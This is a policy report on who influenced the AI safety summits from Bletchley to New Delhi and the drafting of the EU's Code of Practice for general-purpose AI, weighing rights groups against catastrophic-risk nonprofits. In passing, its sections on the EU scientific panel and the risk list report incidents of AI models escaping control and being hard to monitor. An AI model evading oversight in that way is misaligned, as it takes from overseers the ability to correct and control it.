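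Classifying attendees by affiliation also obscures a good deal. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a statement that attendees issued on the first day, lists five academics and researchers alongside seven organisations as signatories. The five, whose institutions mostly count as "neither", included Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable that day, and Deborah Raji, of Berkeley and Mozilla. On the catastrophic-risk side, the attendee list includes Mila, the Quebec institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is among the best-known scientists warning about catastrophe.

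The signatories of this statement wanted governments to act on harms already under way, enforce existing laws, and write new ones requiring independent testing, with redress for people whom AI systems harm. They said that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and that people from outside rich countries were especially scarce. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one of the six catastrophic-risk nonprofits on the list, also signed.

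### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, in Seoul, was smaller and partly online. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls it a "mini summit". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 participants from industry and nine from academia and civil society. At Bletchley, academics and nonprofits had outnumbered industry by 46 to 40.

The Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI remained on the list, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for bias and other flaws, was new. It is closer to the rights side, so each camp had two entries.

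The Seoul summit's agenda was broader than Bletchley's. The hosts made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's programme for the ministers' day had one session on safety and the risks of the most advanced models, and another on energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias. More of the programme therefore covered rights organisations' subjects, although these organisations had fewer places at the summit.

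The day before the Seoul summit opened, six Korean groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and the digital-rights group Jinbonet, objected that the organisers had invited no civil society groups critical of South Korea's AI policy. Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also criticises the hosts for disclosing too little about who would take part, and asks for an open forum in place of "an elite club of a few developed countries". The groups welcomed the effort to raise awareness of AI's risks. They blamed their own government for leaving them out, and didn't mention safety nonprofits.

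### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the main themes as investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. Safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. People still discussed loss of control at some of the roughly 100 side events.

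People who worry about catastrophe also attended the Paris summit. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was there, along with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute also came. Tegmark attended but did not get the agenda he wanted, which is a good reason not to infer much about influence from the Bletchley guest list either.

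The Paris summit angered the catastrophic-risk camp. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the declaration. Tegmark called its text "appeasing words that lack substance", as Euronews (2025) reported, and said the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". Bengio thought world leaders had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Safety researchers regrouped in Singapore in April, and Tegmark described the mood there as "exactly the opposite of Paris", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025).

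Some critics of the safety camp were at least pleased with the change of subject. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* regretted only that Britain and the United States refused to sign, since their signatures would have helped to marginalise speculative risks. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also called the declaration a "welcome shift". Rights organisations could point to some gains. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes the public interest and narrower digital divides among its priorities. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, wrote for AlgorithmWatch that the sustainability of AI had become a lasting part of international politics. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* welcomed Current AI, a new fund for AI in the public interest.

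The French consultation before the AI Action Summit drew responses from more than 11,000 citizens and expert organisations, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance empowering civil society*. But Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), writes that civil society organisations found tickets extremely hard to get. Governments met behind closed doors on the second day and wrote the communiqué without outside input. Before the summit opened, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025) had called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate".

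ARTICLE 19 had signed the letter against Bletchley, but its *AI Summit* (2025) acknowledges that the Bletchley Declaration at least warned of significant risks and the urgency of addressing them. In Paris, the organisation found that discussion of risk was largely absent, industry had the loudest voice, and the language on human rights was weak. It asked governments to prioritise "AI safety, grounded in human rights".

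### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the summits that didn't require an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, published by the Brookings Institution, put recorded attendance at 600,000. The hosts set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, and put civil society sessions on the official programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, credit India with making more space for researchers and campaigners from poorer countries. They come from the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and rights groups together on free expression and privacy, and from a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They saw this access first-hand when they helped run a side event with over 400 people.

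They also report that the organisers kept civil society out on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. "Space was definitely created", they write, but its limits "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Alanoca and Okolo describe the same exclusion and add that the dates overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. They also say that the panel where the sociologist Alondra Nelson criticised these arrangements was held in a distant room, in the last slot of the last day. Nelson and Okolo had both signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley, so they were comparing the two summits from experience.

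Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed the summit's programme of 793 public events just before it began. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but civil society had no plenary of comparable rank. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Titles are a crude measure, since a session on "inclusion" could well have dealt with caste. But the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), writing after the event in *India AI Summit* (2026), also found that job losses, exclusion from welfare and the conditions of data workers were marginal or absent.

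Erika Guevara Rosas was harsher in Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, calling engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights "woefully absent from the start". "Absent" fits the leaders' day but is too strong for the whole week, which had many accredited sessions.

Catastrophic risk had a modest place in Delhi too. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session at which Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, recommended shared reporting of AI incidents. Alanoca and Okolo count AI Safety Connect and a symposium on participatory AI among the gatherings around the summit that now serve people the main agenda leaves out, so by 2026 both camps were more or less on the fringe.

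### Did rights organisations gain when safety receded?

Rights organisations made some gains as catastrophic-risk nonprofits lost ground. More of them attended the summits, and inequality, the environment and public-interest AI moved up the agenda. But they didn't get into the meetings where leaders and executives talked, and they didn't get stronger commitments on rights, which suggests that the nonprofits had not been the main obstacle. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, but Hickok and colleagues say that it falls short on human rights and has no means of tracking voluntary promises. Most of the agenda space that safety lost went to investment and national champions.

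The sequence of summits can't isolate the effect of the early focus on catastrophe, because other factors were also at work. Donald Trump returned to the White House weeks before Paris, and his vice president used the summit to attack regulation. France and India both wanted investors. A rights agenda might have fared badly under those conditions whatever had happened in 2023. The early focus on catastrophe may also have taken up the months when governments were most willing to make rules, in which case its later retreat came too late to help anyone. The summit record doesn't rule this out. But the stronger claim, that catastrophic-risk nonprofits held a place rights organisations would otherwise have filled, doesn't fit Paris or Delhi.

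Some rights advocates now look back on Bletchley more kindly. Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the letter against the summit. Writing in Deccan Herald after the Delhi summit, Tennison called Bletchley "the closest we have come" to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements on companies, and to putting AI's advocates face to face with its critics. Tennison thought the few civil society groups that got in had visibly influenced the chair's summary, although the summit was "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar comparison, complaining that the Paris agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

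"Requirements" is too strong a word for what the early summits obtained, since the companies' promises were voluntary. They did have some effect. CSIS reports that many of the companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul had kept them by the time of the Paris summit, though none presented its safety framework there. Deshmukh and colleagues, two of whom work at or with the AI Now Institute, think such pledges can create an "illusion of progress" and cover a narrow band of future risks, with little on labour, competition or children's safety. Yet they also think Bletchley's focus on existential risk set off a heated debate about present harms. Rights organisations could argue over which harms came first at a summit premised on the need to restrain AI, but that argument is harder to have at one that resembles a trade fair.

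### The UN dialogue and Geneva

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they might call for an end to the summits and work through the UN and other existing bodies instead. The main alternative is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, which addresses one of the Korean groups' objections.

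A forum open to all states can still exclude campaigners. In April 2026 Hickok and colleagues asked that the lead-up to the UN dialogue be open and focused on rights, and that civil society help set the agenda. They suggested as models the Internet Governance Forum and other internet bodies with established procedures for outside contributions. IHRB wanted the meeting to address discrimination in hiring and the treatment of workers who label data and moderate content. These demands came before the meeting, so they don't show how the UN treated civil society once it began.

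Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Hickok and colleagues point out that the series has no secretariat, no agreed procedure for outside contributions and no fixed way to choose hosts, so campaigners start again each time with whatever the new host offers. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but that was unconfirmed in April.

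Opinions on Geneva as a venue differ. IHRB welcomed the choice because the UN's human-rights office is there and has a project on technology companies. Tennison hopes that Switzerland, which is used to referendums, will give the public a voice, provided the planning isn't left to the last minute again. Alanoca and Okolo are warier. Geneva already hosts the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where they say almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies and the organisers censored the researcher Abeba Birhane. Geneva is also one of the world's most expensive cities, and for a small organisation from Nairobi or Manila, the cost of staying there may be a bigger obstacle than getting an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo want help with visas and travel costs, dates that don't exclude people, and a role for civil society in designing the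 agenda.

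## Who held the pen on the EU Code of Practice, and who was only consulted?

Influence is easier to trace in the EU's Code of Practice than at the summits, because the AI Office published the names of the people who would write it. In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) also invited independent experts to apply to lead one of the four working groups.

The AI Office chose thirteen people to lead the Code's four groups. Four of them led the group on transparency and copyright. The other nine led the three groups behind the safety and security chapter: one on identifying and assessing risks, one on reducing them by technical means, and one on managing them inside a company.

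A public consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The chairs and vice-chairs then wrote a first draft, which the Commission released on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Commission's timetable had the working groups discussing the third draft in the week of 17 March. Participants had until 30 March to comment in writing, according to the chairs' opening statement in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The chairs then worked on the final version for more than three months, and the Commission published it on 10 July.

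### The thirteen authors

IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's announcement of the appointments, with a short biography of each person. The AI Office prioritised expertise and independence, and also wanted geographic and gender balance. The last column of this table is a judgment based mainly on those biographies.

| Working group | Name and role | Affiliation at appointment | Main background |
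|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Neither |
| Transparency and copyright | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Goethe University Frankfurt | Neither |
| Transparency and copyright | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Stanford University | Rights or tech policy |
| Transparency and copyright | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | University of Ottawa | Rights or tech policy |
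| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Medical University of Vienna | Neither |
| Risk assessment | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Neither (has worked on both) |
| Risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer | Catastrophic risk |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Université de Montréal and Mila | Catastrophic risk |
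| Technical mitigation | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | KIRA Center, Berlin | Catastrophic risk |
| Technical mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | University of Cambridge | Catastrophic risk |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Stanford University | Rights or tech policy |
| Internal governance | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Center for a New American Security (adjunct fellow) | Catastrophic risk |
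| Internal governance | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Stanford University | Neither |

By this count, five of the thirteen came from work on catastrophic risk, three from rights or technology policy, and five from neither. Several of these classifications are debatable. Zacherl and Rajkumar count as catastrophic-risk researchers because both helped build the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Treating that as ordinary public service would reduce the catastrophic-risk group to three. Samwald works partly on keeping AI systems safe and reliable, and Ziosi, who had earlier worked on algorithmic bias, was researching standards for the most advanced models. Counting both of them with the original five would bring the group to seven.

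The imbalance is larger among the nine people responsible for the safety chapter. All five catastrophic-risk researchers were in that group, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was the only member from rights or technology policy. Castets-Renard, who studies how technology affects human rights and equity, worked on copyright.

Few of the thirteen worked for an organisation in either camp. Privitera ran the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit, and had been lead writer of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Siméon Campos of SaferAI introduces Anderljung as coming from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the catastrophic-risk nonprofits at Bletchley. Nobody came from ARTICLE 19, EDRi or a similar group, though Ziosi had founded AI for People, a nonprofit that promotes technology for the public good. So the complaint that nonprofits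 took the seats is only partly true of the Code. Researchers who shared the catastrophic-risk camp's concerns were very well placed, but the best-known campaigning organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, had no chair.

Some opponents of the Code didn't distinguish between rights organisations and catastrophic-risk nonprofits. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive" rules from working groups "led by members of civil society", although most of the thirteen people who led the groups worked at universities.

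The chairs' backgrounds also don't fully explain the list of risks. Samwald's group was responsible for identifying risks, and only Zacherl in that group came clearly from catastrophic-risk work, while Ziosi knew the research on bias. Bengio's group worked on how companies should reduce the risks they found. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list until the third draft, when the chairs made it optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked. But the thirteen presented each draft jointly, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

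### Was the right expertise scarce?

Campos gave the main defence of these appointments in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from August 2025. Campos argued that few people understand the most advanced models and even fewer know how to manage their risks. Campos called the drafting "a highly expert-driven process" and thought this was a large part of why it succeeded. Participants included all the Western companies developing the most advanced models, as well as specialists from RAND and from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

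This is a good argument for much of the safety chapter. The Code asks companies to estimate, at least roughly, how much risk they are tolerating. In Campos's example, a company might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people. Anyone writing rules for such an estimate needs to know what model tests can and can't show, and in 2024 most of the people who knew this had worked at AI companies, safety institutes or a few nonprofits.

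The argument is weaker for choosing which risks to cover. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and Europe has plenty of equality lawyers and data-protection specialists. They were missing from the safety groups because the AI Office wanted another kind of expert, or perhaps because they didn't apply (the announcement lists only the people appointed). The office did mix disciplines elsewhere, putting a copyright professor and a computer scientist in joint charge of the first working group and praising their "unique combination of expertise" in the announcement. An equality lawyer and a model tester could have jointly chaired a safety group in the same way.

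Campos also had an interest in the outcome. SaferAI had published its own risk-management framework, which Campos said the Code had "largely improved upon". The specialism Campos called scarce is SaferAI's own, though that doesn't make the claim wrong.

### How everyone else took part

In an investigation published in April 2025, insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that commenting in meetings on the code was harder than the AI Office had promised. Most of the nearly 400 organisations the office had approved attended online meetings where they could neither unmute themselves nor type comments. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and voted on each other's. The office normally considered the ten most popular questions, but sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said participants could react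 to speakers only with emojis.

Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline could pass before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

Voting on questions should have favoured civil society if it was as numerous as Google complained, but a group has to know who its allies are to organise votes. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. The council later complained in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that the process had "systematically pushed aside" creative workers and civil society.

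In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office justified the companies' separate workshops with the chairs on the grounds that providers were the Code's main addressees. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The office had promised minutes to all plenary participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any. Without minutes, a rights organisation couldn't know what Google or Meta had argued to the chairs, or respond to it.

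Sources differ on the number of these workshops. The Commission's timetable lists the March 2025 round as the fourth, while Campos mentions more than ten, perhaps counting each working group's session separately. Civil society had one workshop, after the third draft. By then, van der Geest said, officials "told us there would only be minor changes possible".

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, both catastrophic-risk nonprofits, also appear as critics in the investigation. Farrell was milder, saying the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" because the AI Office had included civil society, though the AI Act didn't require it to, while giving providers direct access.

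Uuk's and Farrell's comments make it unlikely that their organisations had anything like the companies' access, but they don't rule out informal contact. Researchers on catastrophic risk form a small community, and a vice-chair could easily have discussed a clause with a former colleague at a nonprofit. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, were looking for companies' influence and would probably have missed such a conversation.

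The Commission denied the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the Commission had advertised workshops for providers only. It would have done better to defend treating providers differently. Officials needed companies to sign the Code, and companies had to be able to follow it, so there was a case for asking them what was practicable. But that doesn't justify the missing minutes or explain why civil society waited until March for a meeting.

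### A walkout and a complaint

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025. It cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It was especially worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. At the same time, the members of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through were protesting that assessing several systemic risks had become voluntary, De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

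Reporters Without Borders gave up more than any other organisation that protested against the drafting, because leaving meant losing any say in the final text. Like other rights organisations, it objected to what the Code left out, but it blamed industry for the omissions.

Other organisations stayed despite their misgivings. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if the groups left.

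Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their June 2025 complaint concerned consultants, not civil society's access. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, with the Brussels think tank CEPS, to support the AI Office during the drafting. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the complainants argued that the two consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

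The consultants seem to have had mostly organisational tasks, such as preparing meetings and collecting questions, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A rights organisation's submission might therefore have reached the chairs partly through a summary by a firm with business ties to Microsoft. Nobody has shown that any summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, though they might be a political problem.

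According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the complainants said that the Commission hadn't answered their follow-up questions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, appears not to have published a decision on the complaint as of early December 2026. She has since dealt with two other AI matters, neither of which settles who should have had access to the Code's chairs. In October 2026 she closed an inquiry into data on the energy use of general-purpose models (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). In November she asked for more openness about how technical standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

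### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office now enforces the rules that the Code helps companies follow, and it has some discretion over which risks to pursue first. In his March 2026 comment article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi described effective altruism and an AI ethics tradition concerned with human rights as competing to set those priorities. He thought the safety unit's links to effective altruism could affect how the office regulates companies. Neither the Commission nor the officials appear to have replied publicly.

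After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests that the office hired them for technical skills, but it doesn't contradict Bertuzzi, since a security engineer can also be an effective altruist.

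It has had trouble finding such people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked or studied with money from effective altruist funders, so an office short of applicants would probably hire a good number of them without intending to. Rights organisations could still reasonably worry about the result. Officials who have spent their careers on biological weapons and loss of control may find a discrimination case less urgent, or not know how to build one.

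The unit's head doesn't fit this pattern well. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy when he got the job in December 2025. The post had been vacant since the AI Office opened in June 2024, so the safety unit had no permanent head throughout the drafting of the Code. That probably gave the outside chairs more room to shape the safety chapter.

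### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed two advisory bodies, which it introduced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). One of them, the scientific panel, has 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. It can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and it advises on how to classify and test models. Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

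People from catastrophic-risk research are prominent on the panel. The Institute for Technology and Humanity notes that its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, comes from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety. It also includes four of the Code's authors: Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald.

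Most of the panel's members are academics, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). Michèle Finck, a law professor, and Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology, have expertise closer to the rights camp's concerns. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which models had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. These are the catastrophic-risk camp's subjects, but an adviser on systemic risk could hardly have ignored incidents that had already happened.

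Rights organisations have their formal place in the advisory forum. The European Commission selected its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. The five permanent members are the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies, and FRA attended the first meeting on 19 June (FRA, 2026).

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the EU AI Act Advisory Forum, counted 36 representatives of registered nonprofits. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL complained that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest. Even that share may be overstated, because trade associations and catastrophic-risk nonprofits can also register as nonprofits. The forum has modest powers, giving opinions when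 the Commission or the board of member states asks for them. In July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 thirty organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, protested to the head of the AI Office about the delay. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026), they argued that without the forum, discussions about banned practices, high-risk systems and fundamental rights took place mainly between the AI Office and the member states. Outsiders needed contacts and a base near Brussels to have any effect. The scientific panel didn't begin any earlier, so the delay isn't evidence that the Commission put safety experts first. But by the time the forum met, officials had already done much of the work on the parts of the Act that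 matter most to rights organisations.

Companies that signed the Code have another separate channel, a Signatory Taskforce, which devoted its fourth meeting to the safety and copyright chapters.

### Which access each camp lacked

Almost none of the nine people responsible for the Code's safety chapter had a background in rights work, and rights organisations had no meeting of their own with the chairs until the text was nearly settled. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits were also left out of the companies' workshops, but several of the nine already knew their arguments. A proposal on testing for biological weapons would have needed little explanation in Bengio's group. Rights organisations with a proposal on discrimination had to persuade people who mostly worked on other subjects, and had to do so through an online form and a popularity vote.

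The AI Office was responsible for both disadvantages, because it selected the chairs and decided whom to invite to workshops. It could have added a rights specialist without removing a safety researcher, since its call for applicants provided for vice-chairs "as appropriate" and set no maximum.

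## Why were risks to fundamental rights made optional in the Code, and what did the final text restore?

The first two drafts of the Code required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs made this assessment optional in the third draft and chose a middle position for the final text. They never put privacy on the list of risks that companies had to assess. The changes are a good test of the crowding-out charge because the same thirteen people wrote every draft.

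### The risk list, draft by draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) proposed six systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies "may identify further systemic risks", and the chairs suggested large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance as examples. They also asked participants how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

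In December the chairs cut the compulsory list to five risks by merging automated research into loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed on the list, with a fuller description. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the examples of models used in "high-stakes automated decision systems" and bias that passes from one model into many products built on it. The chairs put privacy, surveillance and sexual images under a separate heading, "Additional risks for consideration".

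In the first draft, the chairs had already separated risks that companies "will treat" as systemic from risks they "may" add. Corporate Europe Observatory dates this two-tier list to the second draft, in December, which is when the headings appeared. That draft was, if anything, a little firmer on privacy. Companies would "commit to considering" the additional risks, although another clause only "invited" them to.

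| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, Mar 2025 | Final text, Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Privacy | Optional | Additional risk | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional risk | Optional | Company must consider it |
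| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |

Rights organisations disliked the list even while discrimination was on it. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over well-evidenced harms to rights. It also thought the discrimination entry was too narrow, because "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect small minorities and "illegal" tied their testing to laws whose application to these models was unclear. CDT Europe wanted the chairs to add privacy, mass surveillance and sexual images, and to put the least speculative risks first.

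CDT Europe argued partly that money companies spent on testing for bioweapons would leave less for "more concrete risks", especially at small firms. This is the crowding-out charge applied to a company's testing budget, and it is more plausible for a start-up than for Google. CDT Europe also considered loss of control vague and short of evidence. That view was common in 2024 but has become harder to defend. By October 2026 the EU's scientific panel was holding a special meeting about models that had escaped control. The case for including discrimination never depended on that view, because the evidence of bias was good either way.

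The chairs addressed some of these concerns in the second draft by adding notes to protect lawful expression and legitimate scientific research, but they kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal". Other participants may have asked for the same notes.

The third draft, in March 2025, was a much bigger setback for rights organisations. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) records that the chairs had moved discrimination to the optional list, which also included privacy. A company had to consider a risk on that list further only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable to it and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 asked Corporate Europe Observatory, "But what is foreseeable?" and predicted that the companies would decide.

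Optional status also affected the later steps. For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of danger, including one it would not accept. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so if it left discrimination off its list, they would not have to question the omission. CDT argued that the draft actively discouraged companies from looking at rights, which went further than giving them a choice.

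### The dispute over "high-impact capabilities"

The legal case for the optional list goes roughly like this:

1. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, which are only some of the risks their models pose.
2. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which only the most advanced models have.
3. A risk that weaker models pose just as much is therefore not systemic, however many people it affects.
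4. Discrimination and privacy violations are risks of this kind.

The dispute is over how closely a risk must depend on the capabilities the Act refers to, and whether discrimination and privacy risks depend on them closely enough to qualify.

The chairs of the safety chapter held the narrow view themselves. In a statement published with the final text, and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly worried that the duties would apply too widely, because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and expected the Act's threshold for computing power to cover hundreds of models within a few years.

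Eight of the AI Act's negotiators rejected this reading in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in March 2025. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the final talks. The eight argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the test for which risks a covered company must assess.

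They argued that a model can come under the rules because of its capabilities or because of its impact and reach, which the Commission judges by criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, also gives reach as an alternative to capabilities. Once the rules cover a model, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights, with no further test. They also cited Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, and case law that only the EU's legislature may settle the essential rules of a law, so a code couldn't narrow what the legislature had agreed.

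The drafters have the better argument on the wording of Article 3(65). The article mentions reach as one reason why a risk's impact might be significant, not as a replacement for the requirement about capabilities. Annex XIII helps the Commission classify models, not risks. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and a letter that legislators write a year after passing a law carries little legal weight.

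The rest of the Act supports the negotiators' reading. The Commission might bring a model under the rules because half of Europe uses it, even though it is well behind the best models. If systemic risks could come only from the most advanced capabilities, the model's provider might have nothing to assess, and designating it would have been pointless. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law useless.

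Recital 110 also creates a difficulty for the drafters, despite its modest legal status. It lists risks that international work on AI has identified, including bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The drafters cited the recital as a basis for the compulsory risks in the final Code, so they needed some other reason for leaving bias out.

Rights risks don't obviously fail the narrow test anyway. CDT cites research which found that larger models could understand African-American English better and also be more prejudiced against its speakers. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe cited another study showing that models memorise more of their training data, which can include personal data, as their capacity grows. Size isn't the same as capability, and both studies tested models that are now old. But they show that the last step of the drafters'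 argument is a factual claim that could be true of some models and not others.

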